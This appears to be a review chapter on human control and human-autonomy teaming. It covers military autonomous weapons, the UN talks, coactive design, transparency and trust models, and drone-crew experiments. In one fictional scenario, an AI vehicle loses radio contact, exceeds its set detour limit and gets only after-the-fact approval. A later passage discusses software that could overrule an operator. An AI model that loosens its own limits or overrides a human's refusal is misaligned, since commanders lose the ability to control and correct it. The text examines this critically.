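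After an accident, the operator can be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the machine and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France 447, where it is easy to blame the two copilots and overlook the design of the cockpit.

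The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits the idea. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and later charged the operator. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but the accident investigators also criticised Uber's poor oversight of its operators.

Keeping a person in command can therefore make accountability worse if it only ensures that there is someone to blame. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to hold a human further up the chain of command responsible for an AI's decisions. This would spare the soldier at the console, but a general could also be blamed for decisions they had little control over.

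### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control" for authority that a person can really exercise. It has no single agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues take four usual conditions from reviews by Merel Ekelhof and Amanda Eklund:

1. The operator has enough training and experience to make informed decisions, and the system supplies clear and reliable information.
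2. The operator can intervene effectively, for example by changing the system's limits, stopping an attack or switching the system off, and has enough time to understand the situation first.
3. Designers and testers have made sure that the system behaves predictably and reliably.
4. Someone is accountable at every stage, from design to the day the system leaves service.

Supervisory control can meet these conditions, so nobody has to steer the machine.

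The people who fired on the Tornado could have stopped the attack, and a designer can meet that part of the second condition with a button. But they had only about a minute to understand the situation, their information was wrong, and their training encouraged them to trust it. The conditions depend on each other, so a system that meets three of them can still leave its operator without meaningful control. For example, even a well-trained person with plenty of time can't correct a false radar track without other information to compare it with.

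### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues think this standard requires too much supervision. They want to replace it with "meaningful human command", in which a person states what a mission should achieve and a machine decides how to achieve it. The term comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who proposed that commanders write down in advance what an autonomous system may do, much as patients write instructions for their future medical care.

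Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, an approach that grew out of the Prussian army and that NATO has adopted. A commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation, the general method and the intended result. The subordinates work out the details and use their initiative when things change, as long as they stay within the commander's intent.

They have three main reasons for extending this to machines:

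- An enemy can jam the radio link on which direct control depends.
- A machine that has to wait for a person loses the advantage of its speed.
- Armed forces already assign responsibility through command, so they don't need a separate theory of control for each machine.

Their third reason addresses the fear that nobody would be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. They argue that someone always decides to deploy the weapon, and that a chain of people leads up to that decision.

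In one fictional battle, a soldier needs surgery, but enemy missiles make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. The commander turns to an AI-enabled ground vehicle, which offers three routes to the hospital. One is fast but exposed, one is partly hidden, and one is well hidden but slow and steep. The commander chooses the partly hidden route. The vehicle must report at once if it becomes too easy to detect. If leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

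Dust on the track makes the vehicle more visible, so it slows down. This adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey, which is within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about the detour when it is partly complete and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

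### Can a machine serve under mission command?

Robert Bunker assessed in 2020 which principles of mission command could apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues revise his answers in light of their story and recent progress in AI:

| Principle | What it asks for | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Commander and subordinate have confidence in each other | No | No |
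| Shared understanding | Both see the problem in the same way | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense |
| Commander's intent | The subordinate can work from a stated purpose | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | Orders say what to achieve, not how | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | The subordinate acts independently within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | The subordinate can weigh risks and act | Yes | Yes |

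The fictional mission is weak evidence for the four improved answers. The vehicle understands the order, the detour is passable and the casualty stays stable because the story was written that way. The story can illustrate what meaningful human command would involve, but it can't show that a real vehicle could perform as the fictional one does.

The "no" for mutual trust matters because most of the armed forces that Hepworth and colleagues compare list mutual trust as a principle of mission command. They suggest that it may be enough for the commander to trust the vehicle, without the vehicle having to trust the commander.

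They are probably right about that half of the relationship. A lieutenant who takes a risk has to trust that the captain will support a reasonable decision that goes wrong, but a machine can act without that assurance because it has no career to protect.

The commander's confidence in the machine is a bigger problem. A captain trusts a lieutenant in a situation nobody planned for because they share training and values, and because the lieutenant will have to answer for the result. Confidence in a machine comes mainly from testing, which is least informative about situations the testers didn't think of, where initiative matters most. Hepworth and colleagues accept that nobody may be able to predict an AI system's actions in every case. They propose constraining its choices with legal, ethical and military rules, and giving commanders realistic practice with it. Both would help, but the machine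 could still carry out an order in a way its commander didn't intend.

While the radio worked, the vehicle's limits gave the commander a chance to object to a long detour. Once the message failed, the vehicle loosened its own limits, and the commander's approval came too late to prevent the detour. In effect, the commander took responsibility for a decision the vehicle had already made. If the soldier had died on the detour, that approval could have put the commander in a moral crumple zone, blamed for an outcome the commander had little control over.

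The commander could have fixed part of this by saying in advance whether the vehicle should wait, turn back or carry on if it lost contact. Meaningful human command depends heavily on what the machine may do when nobody answers. This is also the difference between levels 5 and 6 on the scale of automation. Carrying on may well be the right default when a wounded soldier depends on the vehicle, but it may not be for a weapon that has lost contact with its operator.

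### The case for keeping direct control

Someone who wants people to keep direct control of weapons can accept mission command for the ambulance and reject it for an attack. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain. These judgements can change in the last minute before an attack, when a bus arrives or a fighter surrenders, and a commander who stated an intent an hour earlier has not judged the new situation.

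A human lieutenant can make that judgement and answer for it. A captain who delegates to a lieutenant passes the decision to another responsible person, but when a captain delegates to a machine, no responsible person makes the later decision. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, similarly says in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control, and that users' understanding of how a system functions is a key part of that control.

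This is a better argument than general distrust of machines, and pointing to the chain of command doesn't fully answer it. Someone may be responsible for deploying a weapon, but that doesn't mean anyone judged the attack that followed.

People who want to keep direct control of weapons have to accept that jamming will make some weapons useless in some battles.

This drawback seems easier to accept in a town than on the open sea. Sparrow and Henschke argue that in some areas every enemy submarine or tank may be a lawful target, and that existing AI can tell them from civilian objects. In a working paper for UN talks in August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature. That would include a tank but not a house with soldiers inside. Such a rule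 would let machines make some decisions but exclude them from many of the cases in which last-minute human judgement matters most.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts has done most of the detailed work. The central disagreement is whether the law always requires direct control when a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise their control beforehand. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, put this question to delegates, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

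The experts moved away from "meaningful human control". Their December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), asks for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, it says, states should:

- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
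- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission's parameters without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable itself
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

This allows something like meaningful human command, because people can set most of these limits before an attack. But if the ambulance in the story had been a weapon, exceeding its limit after losing contact could have broken the rule on mission parameters.

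The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes. The wording had changed since December, and governments disagreed about what they had accepted. Shortly before adoption, Turkey said the references to control and human judgement should not "be read as requiring constant direct human control", according to a United Nations transcript. At a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia said human control was important but each state should decide what form it took.

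The experts did make progress on which weapons they were discussing. In den Bosch explained that the report's description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a drone that can select and attack targets by itself may count as an autonomous weapon even if its operators approve every shot.

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules. Decisions need consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. ABC News reported that on 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), this allows two years to suggest regulations, which could be binding or optional.

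For now, the US Air Force's rule on releasing weapons is a national policy, and the United States could change it without breaking any new international agreement.

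## How human-autonomy teaming works

A rule about who may release a weapon applies for only a few seconds of a flight. For the rest of the flight, the pilot and the drone have to coordinate, which is hard if the pilot can't predict the drone and the drone's software has no information about what the pilot wants. Human-autonomy teaming is an approach to designing for this problem that doesn't require the human to give up command. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a US Army review, describes software that can work out its own courses of action but stays subordinate to its supervisor, much as a soldier is subordinate to a commander.

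### What counts as a human-autonomy team

*Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a 2023 review, treats a definition by O'Neill and colleagues as central to the field. The definition has four conditions:

- At least one person and at least one autonomous agent, meaning a computer-based entity with some self-government, work towards a common goal.
- Their activities and results depend on each other.
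- Each has a distinct role, and the people recognise the agent as a member of the team.
- The agent reaches at least level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation.

The level requirement excludes ordinary automation. At level 4, a search robot suggests a room and its operator drives it there, while at level 5 the robot drives itself once the operator approves the suggestion. O'Neill and colleagues reason that people are unlikely to see agency, the capacity to act on one's own initiative, in software that only finds or narrows options. They call levels 5 and 6 partial autonomy, and levels 7 to 10 high autonomy.

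They used this threshold to decide which experiments to include in a review, and it is convenient for that, but it is a rough guide to teamwork. The level 4 robot and the level 5 robot suggest the same action and differ only in who carries it out. A level 10 machine is well above the threshold even though it ignores the operator, so the other conditions have to exclude it.

Whether people recognize an AI as a teammate depends on them as much as on the machine, so the same software could form a team with one crew but not with another. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026) reports that people tend to view AI as a subordinate rather than a true teammate.

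In *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese counts 76 studies that met the criteria, all of them simulations. O'Neill and colleagues excluded work with physical robots because a robot's body might change how people respond to it. Applying their findings to physical robots is therefore an extrapolation.

Lyons and colleagues list five essential elements of a team: agency, communication, shared intent, shared mental models and interdependence. They require a high level of agency, whereas O'Neill and colleagues accept partial agency. Communication, shared intent and shared mental models concern how team members keep track of each other. These three are harder to check than a level on a scale, but closer to what a designer has to build.

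Lyons and colleagues also separate autonomy from human-likeness. People respond socially to Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, although it has no autonomy. An automated warehouse cart might plan its own work and steer around people without any social relationship with them. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* describes teaming as the most interdependent kind of collaboration, with social bonding added. But an operator could coordinate well with a robot without feeling attached to it, so bonding may help but doesn't seem to be required.

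### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives the most detailed method for building such a team. Like Dekker and Woods, Johnson and colleagues think that assigning tasks leaves out coordination, and their method focuses on it.

Capacity is everything a person or robot needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills and resources. A robot that fetches drinks may know where the refrigerator is but lack enough battery charge to get there. A person or robot that lacks a required capacity has a dependency, and interdependence is the set of relationships a team uses to manage its dependencies.

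Some of these relationships are "hard", meaning the team can't do the job without them. Others are "soft", meaning they only make the work faster or more reliable. A person who warns a colleague to watch their step provides soft support. Johnson and colleagues think great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft relationships.

Meeting one dependency can create another. For example, a blind person may rely on a guide dog to find a safe path, but then needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

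The method has six steps:

1. Break the job into subtasks and list the capacities that each requires.
2. List the possible arrangements, with one member performing the subtask and the others supporting.
3. Rate each member's capacity to perform and to support, using four colours.
4. Look for relationships that are necessary or would help.
5. Work out what the members must be able to observe, predict and direct for those relationships to work.
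6. Build something that meets these requirements, and check how it affects the rest of the job.

The colours mean different things for performers and supporters:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Can make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Can make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it, but needs help | Must help for it to succeed |
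| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

### One row of the table: opening a door

Suppose a search robot with an arm reaches a closed door. Its operator is outside the building and watches through the robot's camera. One subtask is to grasp the handle, and one capacity this requires is recognising the handle. The robot's software usually gets this right but sometimes picks out a lock or a coat hook. The row might look like this:

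| Required capacity | Robot performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the handle | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Green |

In the first arrangement, the robot is marked yellow because it makes mistakes, and the operator is marked yellow because a person watching could catch them. In the second, the operator can recognise a handle without help, but the robot could save time by highlighting likely handles.

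The Fitts list would give this job to the operator, who is better at it. The interdependence table leaves several options open. If the designer wants the robot to find handles and the operator to help when it is unsure, this choice creates requirements on both sides:

| Requirement | For the operator | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Can see the door and the spot the robot has chosen | Can receive the answer and match it to the right door |
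| Predictability | Knows that the robot will ask when it is unsure and wait before reaching | Has a time limit within which an answer should come |
| Directability | Can move the robot's target to the real handle | Can call for the operator's attention |

An alert, a time limit and a camera image with a marker that the operator can drag would meet most of these requirements. The designer still has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a 2001 system by Fong, in which a robot that was unsure about an obstacle sent a picture to the operator's handheld computer and asked whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

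Other rows may have no such remedy. If the robot had no hand, both it and an operator outside the building would be red for turning the handle. The table would then show that the team needs another member or another way in.

### Where coactive design breaks down

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 DARPA competition in which teams operated a simulated humanoid robot over a slow connection. One task was to pick up a hose. Johnson's team tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back. This often failed because the robot could not check its own grip and the playback gave the operator no chance to check it.

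They then played the recording one step at a time and showed the operator each movement in advance. The operator could observe and predict the robot but could not direct it, so a bad step still meant abandoning the whole sequence. The version that worked let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. Half of the 50 recorded sequences in the competition's hose tasks ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time.

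The operator gave 99 percent of arm commands by moving a virtual arm, which turned red if the real arm couldn't reach the chosen position. The designers had also kept the cruder option of moving each joint separately. The operator rarely used it, but three of the five hose runs would have failed without it, so frequency of use was a poor guide to whether to keep it.

The team finished first, but one win can't show how much the method contributed, compared with a good walking algorithm or a skilled operator.

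To fill in the table, a designer needs a breakdown of the task, knowledge of what each member can do, and a guess about the conditions. The result is a list of relationships to support and what each one requires. The method doesn't determine which mechanism to build, a choice Johnson and colleagues call more of an art than a science. The colours also describe the machine at one point in its development, so a software update can make them wrong. The paper doesn't directly address how to limit the effort of coordinating. Every yellow cell suggests a way a person could help, and a designer who supports all of them may give the operator more work than driving the robot by hand would.

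### Shared mental models

The door example assumes that the operator knows when the robot will ask for help. This knowledge is part of a shared mental model, a team's common understanding of its work. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divides this model into a task model, which covers goals and procedures, and a team model, which covers roles and expectations. For the search, the task model might include what counts as a searched room, and the team model the rule that the robot asks about doubtful handles and the operator answers within 20 seconds.

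People build their side of the model through training, briefings and messages during the work. The robot's side consists of stored data and rules, so the two sides are "shared" only in that they lead to the same expectations. When they do, team members need to communicate less. An operator who knows the robot has trouble with round knobs can start looking at the image before the robot sends a request. Lyons and colleagues note that members of effective human teams tend to send information before anyone requests it.

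Lyons and colleagues point out that sharing all information among team members would waste computing power and bandwidth, and would leave little reason to have separate members. A designer therefore has to decide what each member needs to know and when.

The models can also differ without anyone noticing. In a simulated maze that Baber and colleagues describe in *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, a red square is something to collect for one agent and a trap for another. The message "red square ahead" would attract the first agent and should warn off the second, so the sender has to explain what the square means for the receiver. The same problem arises if an operator tells a robot that a room is "clear", meaning that nobody is in it, and the robot's software takes this to mean that the floor has no obstacles.

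### The transparency model

A person also needs current information about a machine's decisions. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory developed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model to specify what this information should be. Barnes and colleagues describe its three levels, which would look like this for the search robot:

1. The agent's actions and plans. The robot reports that it is going to open the left-hand door.
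2. Its reasoning. It adds that rubble blocks the right-hand door.
3. The outcomes it predicts. It expects to be inside in two minutes, and may add that there is a 30 percent chance that the door is locked.

The levels correspond to perceiving a situation, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. They are kinds of information, and a higher level doesn't mean the robot has more authority. A designer has to supply the agent's plans, reasons and forecasts so that the operator accepts good recommendations and rejects bad ones.

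In one experiment that Barnes and colleagues review, people chose between two plans for a group of uncrewed vehicles. The agent's preferred plan was right 63 percent of the time. People chose better when they saw the agent's reasoning as well as its plan, and the extra information didn't measurably increase their workload or slow them down. Information about uncertainty improved decisions in a follow-up experiment, but offered no clear advantage in studies of a small robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers.

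More explanation can also hurt operators' performance. In a simulated convoy, short explanations made operators less likely to follow the agent's bad advice, but superfluous information made them perform worse.

Some machines can't easily supply the second level. Lyons and colleagues discuss deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Nobody writes down its reasons, and some of its actions look alien. They describe a Pac-Man agent that ignored nearby food and moved closer to a hostile ghost. In another game, a spacecraft learned to spin as it flew. The spinning was just as hard to explain, but a human partner could still work with the spacecraft.

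This suggests that a partner may not need every action explained, as long as the actions that affect the partner are predictable. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the operator can't see how a planner works out its options, but can see each option's predicted results, such as fuel and time to the target. This is enough to compare the options, but it doesn't help much if the planner has left out something important.

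### Communicating intent in both directions

Intent is narrower than a shared mental model. It consists of a team member's current goal and planned next step. Lyons and colleagues give the example of a robot that says it plans to complete the tasks in area 3. If the robot adds that it chose those tasks because they matter to its partner, it also connects its action to a common goal.

The other direction is harder, because people often leave out their reasons. An operator who says "try the next door" might mean the nearest door or the next one on a list. Barnes and colleagues describe three grades of language processing, from recognising a fixed set of commands, to handling dialogue within a specialised field, to handling open conversation. In 2017 they thought open conversation was difficult and possibly impractical for some combat settings. Current AI models can hold an open conversation,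 so the harder problem now is often making sure the machine has understood what the person is trying to achieve.

A machine can also infer intent from what a person does. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of someone's choices, assumes the person was trying to maximize some reward, and looks for a reward that would explain those choices. If an operator keeps sending the robot past empty offices to rooms where it has detected voices, the software might infer that finding people matters more than covering the whole floor. It could then suggest rooms with voices first.

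The same choices may also fit another goal. If the rooms with voices are also nearest the exit, the operator may be trying to keep the robot's escape route short. Lyons and colleagues add that most methods of this kind analyse the record afterwards and assume that the person's preferences stay the same. A search team's priorities can change as soon as someone smells gas. They cite one algorithm that updates its estimate as preferences change, and describe it as the first to do so.

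A robot can deal with some of this by asking the operator a short question, such as whether to look for people or finish the floor. But the question interrupts the operator, so the designer has to compare how disruptive the interruption would be with how harmful a wrong guess would be.

### Changing who is in control

A team may also need to change its roles during a task. Barnes and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this:

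- In adaptive automation, the system makes the change, as in the adaptive allocation that Abbass describes.
- In adjustable automation, the person decides when to hand over or take back a task.
- In a mixed-initiative system, people and software share decisions as they work, and the system can include both of the other methods.

Adaptive automation needs a measurement and a threshold. Suppose a system estimates the operator's workload on a scale from 0 to 100 and takes over opening doors when the estimate passes 80. This might reduce the workload to 75. If the system handed the task back as soon as the estimate fell below 80, the workload would rise again and the task would keep switching between the operator and the system. Handing it back only below 60 would prevent this.

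The measurement can also mislead, since a raised heart rate may mean that the operator is overloaded or has just run up the stairs. The designer or operator sets the thresholds in advance, so an unforeseen event may not trigger a change. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (2026) reports that human-autonomy teams struggle to reorganise in novel situations. The review also describes an assistance system for navy ships that can vary its support from manual to increasingly automated.

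The operator can stay in charge by agreeing before the mission whose decisions take precedence and when. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a missile is incoming and the operator can override the defence system until a critical moment, after which it fires automatically. The operator accepts this limit beforehand because there will be no time to discuss it later.

Adjustable automation avoids unwanted switches but relies on a busy person to notice that they need help. One way to make adjustments quicker is to prepare "plays", standard plans that an operator can call as a sports coach would. In a US military project on defending a coastal base, the operator calls a play, and the software picks the vehicles and routes. The operator can then adjust the plan or choose another.

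### The ladder of trust

Baber and colleagues base the choice of who does a task on how much the members trust each other, and they let that trust rise and fall during the mission. This is their ladder of trust. They divide trust into three parts:

- Capability is whether a team member can do the task now. This includes being in the right place and not being busy with something else.
- Predictability is how likely the member is to succeed.
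- Integrity is whether the member keeps to the mission's priorities and to its legal and ethical limits, even when its own goal pulls the other way.

Suppose two robots could open a door. The nearer one has the better arm but has failed at the last three doors, while the other is slower but has succeeded every time. A team comparing specifications would pick the first robot, but one using the ladder may pick the second. Baber and colleagues suggest choosing the next most suitable member when the others don't trust the most suitable one, as long as the replacement would also respect the mission's limits.

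They also propose treating an allocation as a contract between the member that does the task and the members it affects. In the example, a robot waiting to enter the room could object if the slower robot would delay it for too long.

To put numbers on this, they convert the colours of coactive design into scores, with 3 for green, 2 for yellow, 1 for orange and 0 for red. They apply these to four simulated agents in the maze:

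| Function | Leader | Collector | Gate-user | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move through the maze | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Help teammates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gather tokens | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Communicate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

The totals are meant to indicate how flexible each agent is, but they don't show how well it can do a particular job. The collector and the neutral agent both score 9, yet only the collector can gather tokens and only the neutral agent is fully able to free a trapped teammate. Adding the scores also treats the gaps between colours as equal, though moving from "can't do it" to "needs help" may not be worth the same as moving from "unreliable" to "reliable".

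The researchers based the scores on assumptions about the agents' roles, and no people took part. The maze therefore shows that trust scores can rise and fall during a mission, but not that using them improves allocation. A robot that loses trust early may get no more doors to open, and so have no chance to show that it has improved.

Baber and colleagues want the whole group to share accountability for a failed mission. This is hard to reconcile with the demand for a responsible chain of command over weapons, because sharing responsibility among several people and robots can leave nobody answerable for the result.

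### The Privileged Sensing Framework

Most of these methods check whether the machine is fit for a task, but the US Army's Privileged Sensing Framework also checks the person. The framework treats the person as a special kind of sensor whose judgement is not automatically final, according to the Army Research Laboratory's account in R&D World's *New Study Challenges Long-Accepted Views on Human-Autonomy Interaction* (2017). It combines information from people and machines, and gives more weight to whichever source is more capable in the current conditions.

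People vary, and the person meant to back up the software may be tired or looking elsewhere. The framework combines the information from each source into one judgement, using an estimate of how reliable each source is at the time.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. It uses a standard rule of probability, not the Army's algorithm. An operator thinks there is a tripwire behind a door, but the robot's sensor indicates that there isn't. Before either judgment, the chance of a tripwire was 50 percent. The sensor is right 80 percent of the time, and the operator is right 90 percent of the time when rested and 60 percent when exhausted. The sensor's errors are independent of the operator's.

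A rested operator's report makes a wire 9 times as likely as no wire, because 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The sensor's report divides those odds by 4, because 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, leaving odds of 9 to 4, or a 69 percent chance of a wire. An exhausted operator's report makes a wire only 1.5 times as likely as no wire, so dividing by 4 gives odds of 0.375 to 1, or a 27 percent chance. The operator's fatigue therefore changes whether a wire is more likely than not.

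But a 27 percent chance of a tripwire is still a good reason not to open the door. Weighing the reports produces an estimate of the risk, and somebody has to decide separately how much risk is acceptable. The estimate also depends on knowing that the operator is exhausted and how much exhaustion affects this particular judgement.

The Army's researchers reported that the framework significantly improved joint performance in simulations. Amar Marathe, one of the researchers, said it preserves the human as the central authority while letting a system detect and reduce the effects of decisions that could lead to catastrophe. These aims can conflict when a person is tired. People keep a veto over starting an action if the system only blocks the tired person's dangerous orders, but they lose it if the system can overrule that person's refusal to act. Overruling a refusal to release a weapon would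 also break the US Air Force's rule.

### What the approach assumes about machines and people

A team needs a machine that shares its goals, which for a robot means software that ranks outcomes roughly as the team would, even when conditions change. In Baber and colleagues' maze, the collector may leave the shortest route to gather tokens while the others are trying to escape. It is doing what its designer asked, and its goal conflicts with the team's only because of the situation. Lyons and colleagues limit the problem by giving the team narrow goals within those of a larger organisation. For example, an army can set the purpose of a search, so the robot doesn't have to work out why searching is worthwhile.

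The machine's behaviour must also be explainable, at least where it affects the human partner. This requirement may exclude some of the most capable software. Lyons and colleagues think people may have to do some of the adapting, by learning how a machine tends to behave even if it can't explain why.

People must have enough attention left to coordinate. In the hose tasks, the operator paused the recorded movements about nine times per run and corrected them about seven times. Runs could last up to 30 minutes, so the operator intervened at least once every two minutes or so, while giving full attention to one robot. One person could not give that much help to every robot in a large fleet.

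People also need calibrated trust, which means relying on the machine when it is right and not when it is wrong. Barnes and colleagues call relying on unreliable automation "misuse" and failing to rely on reliable automation "disuse". An operator who approves every handle the robot picks without checking will misuse it, but checking every handle loses most of the benefit of having the robot.

Some team-building techniques could upset this balance. Lyons and colleagues cite a finding that people judged a robot's benevolence and integrity more favourably when it stated a self-sacrificing intent. A search robot that says it will enter a dangerous room first to protect its operator may therefore gain trust even though it is no better at recognising door handles.

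## Do human-autonomy teams work, and is the machine a teammate?

An operator can trust a robot without the two of them searching a building any better, so the case for human-autonomy teaming depends on how well such teams perform. One of the most direct tests used software as the pilot in a three-member drone crew and compared it with human pilots.

### Software in the pilot's role

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a simulation in which a crew flies one drone and photographs targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route and tells the pilot about each target. The pilot controls the drone's heading, altitude and speed. The photographer sets the camera, agrees on an altitude and speed with the pilot, and reports when the picture is good. The crew members communicate only by text chat, and the right messages have to arrive before the drone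 flies past the target.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the software pilot with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human memory, attention and skill, and gave it about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words.

An earlier experiment in the same project tested whether people treat a teammate differently when they believe it is a machine. A person was the pilot in every team, but the researchers told half the teams that the pilot was a computer. The navigators and photographers in those teams gave the pilot more suggestions, which Cooke and colleagues interpret as a greater need for control. They also liked the pilot more.

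The main experiment had 30 teams, with ten in each of three conditions:

- Software flew the drone.
- A novice, recruited like the other participants, flew it.
- A trained member of the research staff flew it, following a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments.

Each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, with 11 or 12 targets in each. The first three measures in this table have a maximum of 1,000:

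| Average | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Trained pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| General status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The software teams' lead over the novice teams in mission score was not statistically significant. In their journal report of the experiment, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) say that the software teams performed as well as the novice teams on missions but photographed targets less efficiently. With only ten teams in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in mission scores. The software teams got worse between the first mission and the last, while the teams with trained pilots improved.

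The researchers made allowances for the software in this comparison. It had trouble understanding ordinary messages, so they gave people templates to follow, such as "The next waypoint is TKE. It is a target." It would probably have failed to understand a typing error like "haere" for "H-area". In four of its 50 missions, the software stopped interacting with its crew. The researchers treated those scores as missing and filled them in with statistical estimates, although a real drone crew would have to count those missions as failures.

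Communication was one of the software's main weaknesses. Members of good teams send information before anyone asks for it ("pushing"), so they spend less time requesting it ("pulling"). The software teams sent the fewest status updates and had to repeat their requests most often. Cooke and colleagues also point out that members of the other teams asked fewer questions about each other's status as they practiced, but members of the software teams did not. However, the software teams had less room to improve, since they asked only 5.5 such questions on average in the first mission, while the novice teams were still asking 7.4 in the last.

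The software had done much better in testing, scoring 889 over 120 runs with simple software agents in the other two roles, well above the novices' average in the experiment. It scored 608 when people filled those roles. Technical failures may explain some of the fall. But a designer who used the test runs to compare abilities, following the Fitts list, would have assigned the role to the software.

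The trained pilots' results suggest that one member who coordinates well can improve a whole team. But these pilots had both a script and more experience with the task, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Cooke and colleagues suggest that an expert software teammate could train human crews in the same way, but their experiment didn't test this because the expert was a person.

### The wider experimental record

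The 76 simulation studies that O'Neill and colleagues reviewed overlap a good deal. Eighteen of the articles used the same drone-crew simulation, and another 15 shared a second military simulation. The reviewers also counted separately any articles that analysed different variables from the same data, so there are fewer independent experiments than articles.

All-human teams almost always performed better than mixed ones. In the main exception, a study by Fan and others, the mixed teams did better, probably because the software helped them manage their workload.

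Mixed teams with more reliable software consistently did better, and training people to work with the software also helped. Greater autonomy generally went with better performance and lower workload. But in 11 of the 15 articles on autonomy, greater autonomy meant that the software did more tasks, which naturally leaves people with less work. Those results provide little evidence about whether software should have more authority over decisions.

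The review also contains little evidence about large teams. In 45 of the articles, one person worked with one software agent, and only one article covered teams with several of each. Researchers had hardly studied teams like a fighter pilot and a second crew member who share several drones.

*Team cognition in remote maritime operations* reports that mixed teams score significantly lower than all-human teams on noticing and responding to unexpected events together. It attributes this to software that doesn't anticipate what its partners need. In the drone experiment, the software teams overcame fewer unexpected obstacles than the novice teams, but the difference was not significant.

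O'Neill and colleagues finished searching for studies in May 2020. Current AI models can easily read misspelt messages, so they overcome part of the drone software's handicap. It is less clear whether they can tell when a busy colleague needs information and when a message would only distract them.

### People and AI against the better of the two

An employer who can't replace the AI with a person may still be able to use the AI alone, so a fair test compares the combination with both the person alone and the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) made this comparison by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

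They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. A g of 0.5 means a gap of half a standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

Results from an experimenter named Cabrera and others, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe, show how this can happen. People did two tasks with AI systems of equal accuracy:

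| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI made people much better at spotting fake reviews, but it did better still on its own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own. Someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI.

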